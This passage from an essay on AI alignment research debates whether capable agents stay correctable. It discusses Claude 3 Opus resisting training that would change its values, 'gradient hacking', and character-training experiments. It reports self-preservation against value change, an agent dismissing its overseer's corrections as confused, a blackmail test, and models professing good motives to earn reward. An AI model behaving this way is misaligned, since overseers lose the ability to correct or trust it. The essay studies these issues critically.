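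Some faults could stay hidden until then. Gillen gives examples from people, who may have an ambition they never think about until it becomes achievable, or habits that please their parents but that they drop after examining them. An agent might also behave well by imagining what an overseer would think, until it becomes clever enough to win every argument with the imaginary overseer. Asking the agent about such faults may not help much, because it has to guess about its future self just as the researchers do. Developers also can't easily tell whether training against a bad behaviour removed its cause or only taught the model to pass the test. Gillen concludes that this route to a corrigible superhuman AI is almost certain to fail.

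Dearnaley replied that the agent helps more as the problem gets harder. On this view, an agent that knows it doesn't fully understand people's interests will ask questions, accept corrections and study the evidence, and it should find more of its own errors as it becomes more capable. Gillen answered that such agents stop accepting corrections after enough updates, and that the dangerous faults are ones an agent would not correct by itself.

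Dearnaley and Gillen disagree partly about how an agent should interpret a correction. Suppose an assistant puts the odds at 1,000 to 1 that its flattery is fine, and thinks a complaint from its overseer is four times as likely if the flattery is actually a fault. Five independent complaints bring the odds to about even, and further complaints will convince it that the flattery is a fault. But if it has decided that its overseer is confused and would complain either way, even a thousand complaints leave the odds unchanged. Dearnaley thinks a good reasoner would reach that point only if people really had become unreliable, and that even then strong enough evidence should make it look for an explanation it had missed. Gillen wants an agent that people can still correct when its reasoning about them has gone wrong.

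Another commenter suggested that an agent might notice its values starting to shift and warn people before the shift is complete. People who lose their religion, for example, often go through stages of doubt. Gillen agreed that this could sometimes work, but thought many such changes would be too quick or too messy to catch.

Gillen seems overconfident to me, because that confidence rests on judgements about the inner workings of systems that don't exist yet. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 already has a similar underlying problem on a small scale, since its good behaviour in the blackmail test did not fully carry over to unfamiliar situations.

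### Did Claude 3 Opus help to train itself?

Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024, may be a real case of good values strengthening themselves. In one experiment, it read that further training would make it comply with harmful requests. It objected with what looked like real distress, and it reasoned about protecting its values far more often than other models did. Fiora Starlight's *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?* (2026) gives an explanation first proposed by Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models.

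Claude 3 Opus often explains its motives when nobody has asked. In one conversation about retiring old models, it added that it spoke "out of a genuine love for humanity and desire to do good". According to the hypothesis, such statements affected its training as follows:

1. The model writes that it is acting out of concern for others.
2. Those words become part of the text it is continuing, so the rest of its answer is more likely to show the same concern.
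3. The answer earns a reward, and training strengthens whatever produced it, including the stated motive.
4. The model becomes more likely to write and act this way next time.

Starlight supports this with evidence that the effects of narrow training can spread. In one study, models trained to give antiquated names for birds also became old-fashioned on other subjects. Starlight also argues that training should reinforce the processes that are active while the model writes, because it barely changes the weights that feed into a network's inactive units. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the active processes are the ones the model's words describe. A model could profess concern for others because such talk earns rewards.

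"Gradient hacking" usually means that a model deliberately shapes its own training. Starlight thinks that Claude 3 Opus probably did nothing so strategic in its real training, and the model denied having such a plan. So even if the hypothesis is right, the model probably did not choose its lessons. Its values would have entered them through the way it wrote. Starlight also says that the process amplifies a model's existing tendencies, whether good or bad. An early version of GPT-4 that had not been trained as an assistant reasoned selfishly in a similar experiment, and the same process could have strengthened that selfishness.

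Oliver Daniels (2026), in *Character Training Induces Motivation Clarification*, tested where the habit of explaining motives might come from. The likely source was character training, which Anthropic introduced with Claude 3. Daniels gave GPT-4.1 a simple version of this training, using DPO on about 350 examples and a list of 15 traits, such as putting humanity's good before its own interests. Daniels then ran the trained model in the experiment about harmful requests and used another model to check GPT-4.1's private reasoning for unprompted explanations of motives.

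They appeared in every case. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed them almost as often, and other models much less often. The retrained GPT-4.1 also refused every harmful request. So character training can quickly produce the habit in a model from a different company.

The experiment doesn't show that the habit then improves a model's values, because character training might cause the statements and the good conduct separately. The result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also a problem for the hypothesis. Starlight contrasts Claude 3 Opus with this model, which showed no distress when it complied with a harmful request. If both models explain their motives about equally often, the habit alone can't account for the difference. Starlight replied that the statements help only if they read as sincere. This may be right, but unless someone measures sincerity before the training and then predicts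 the outcome, the claim could explain any result. Daniels's model was also somewhat incoherent and prone to grand declarations, so the findings may not apply to a more carefully trained one.

A more basic objection is that if a model explains its good motives in every answer, training rewards some answers containing the statement and penalises others, so the two effects should cancel. The selection term of Price's equation captures this through the covariance between the statement and the reward. Suppose half of a model's answers include the statement, and they earn an average reward of 0.6 while the others earn 0.5. The covariance is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.025. With the same difference in reward, it falls to about 0.005 when 95% of answers include the statement and to zero when all of them do, at which point selection can no longer reinforce the habit.

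Before that point, the statement can spread only if the judge prefers answers that include it. The judge may favour statements of good motives, in which case a model could win the same reward with insincere ones. Or the statement may steer the model towards better answers, which the judge would prefer even if it ignored the statement. The model's own words help improve it only in the second case. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by deleting the statements before the judge reads the answers, while leaving them in the text that the model trains on. If the statements still spread, it would be because they had improved the rest of the answer.

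Even if Claude 3 Opus did strengthen its own good values, it is an uncomfortable example for Christiano's argument, because the behaviour that impressed Starlight was resistance to a change in its values. The resistance looks admirable because the change was a bad one, but a model with slightly wrong values and the same determination would also resist a good change.

### Do current systems choose by their values?

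Most of the systems in the experiments choose their lessons by a score, such as SEAL's marks on a reading test or Absolute Zero's reward for difficulty. These scores would give a model much the same incentives whether its values were excellent or terrible. Lessons don't have to be evaluated for whether they would make the model a better agent, so these systems don't test Christiano's argument or Omohundro's.

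A model's values matter more when it grades open-ended answers. But it grades them by its existing taste, which is different from wanting better taste. Whether such grading corrects the model depends on where it starts, as with majority voting. Agents that manage their own memories have more freedom, but they choose what to keep mostly based on past success.

In an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Max Harms proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal and noted that essentially no empirical work had followed, with no benchmarks or training runs. A first experiment could be quite simple. Researchers could offer a model real choices between courses of training and tell it how each would affect its helpfulness and candour. By varying how much helpfulness the model would lose, they could find the most it would give up for candour and compare that with what its developers would accept.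 They would then give the model the training it chose and repeat the test.

If the two prices moved closer together over several rounds, the model would be in something like Christiano's basin. If the model's price stayed the same, the model would be preserving its values, and if its price moved further from the other, the lessons would be making the error worse. The researchers should also ask the model to choose once by its own preference and once by what its developers would want. If the answers differed, the model would know what its developers wanted but not share their preference.
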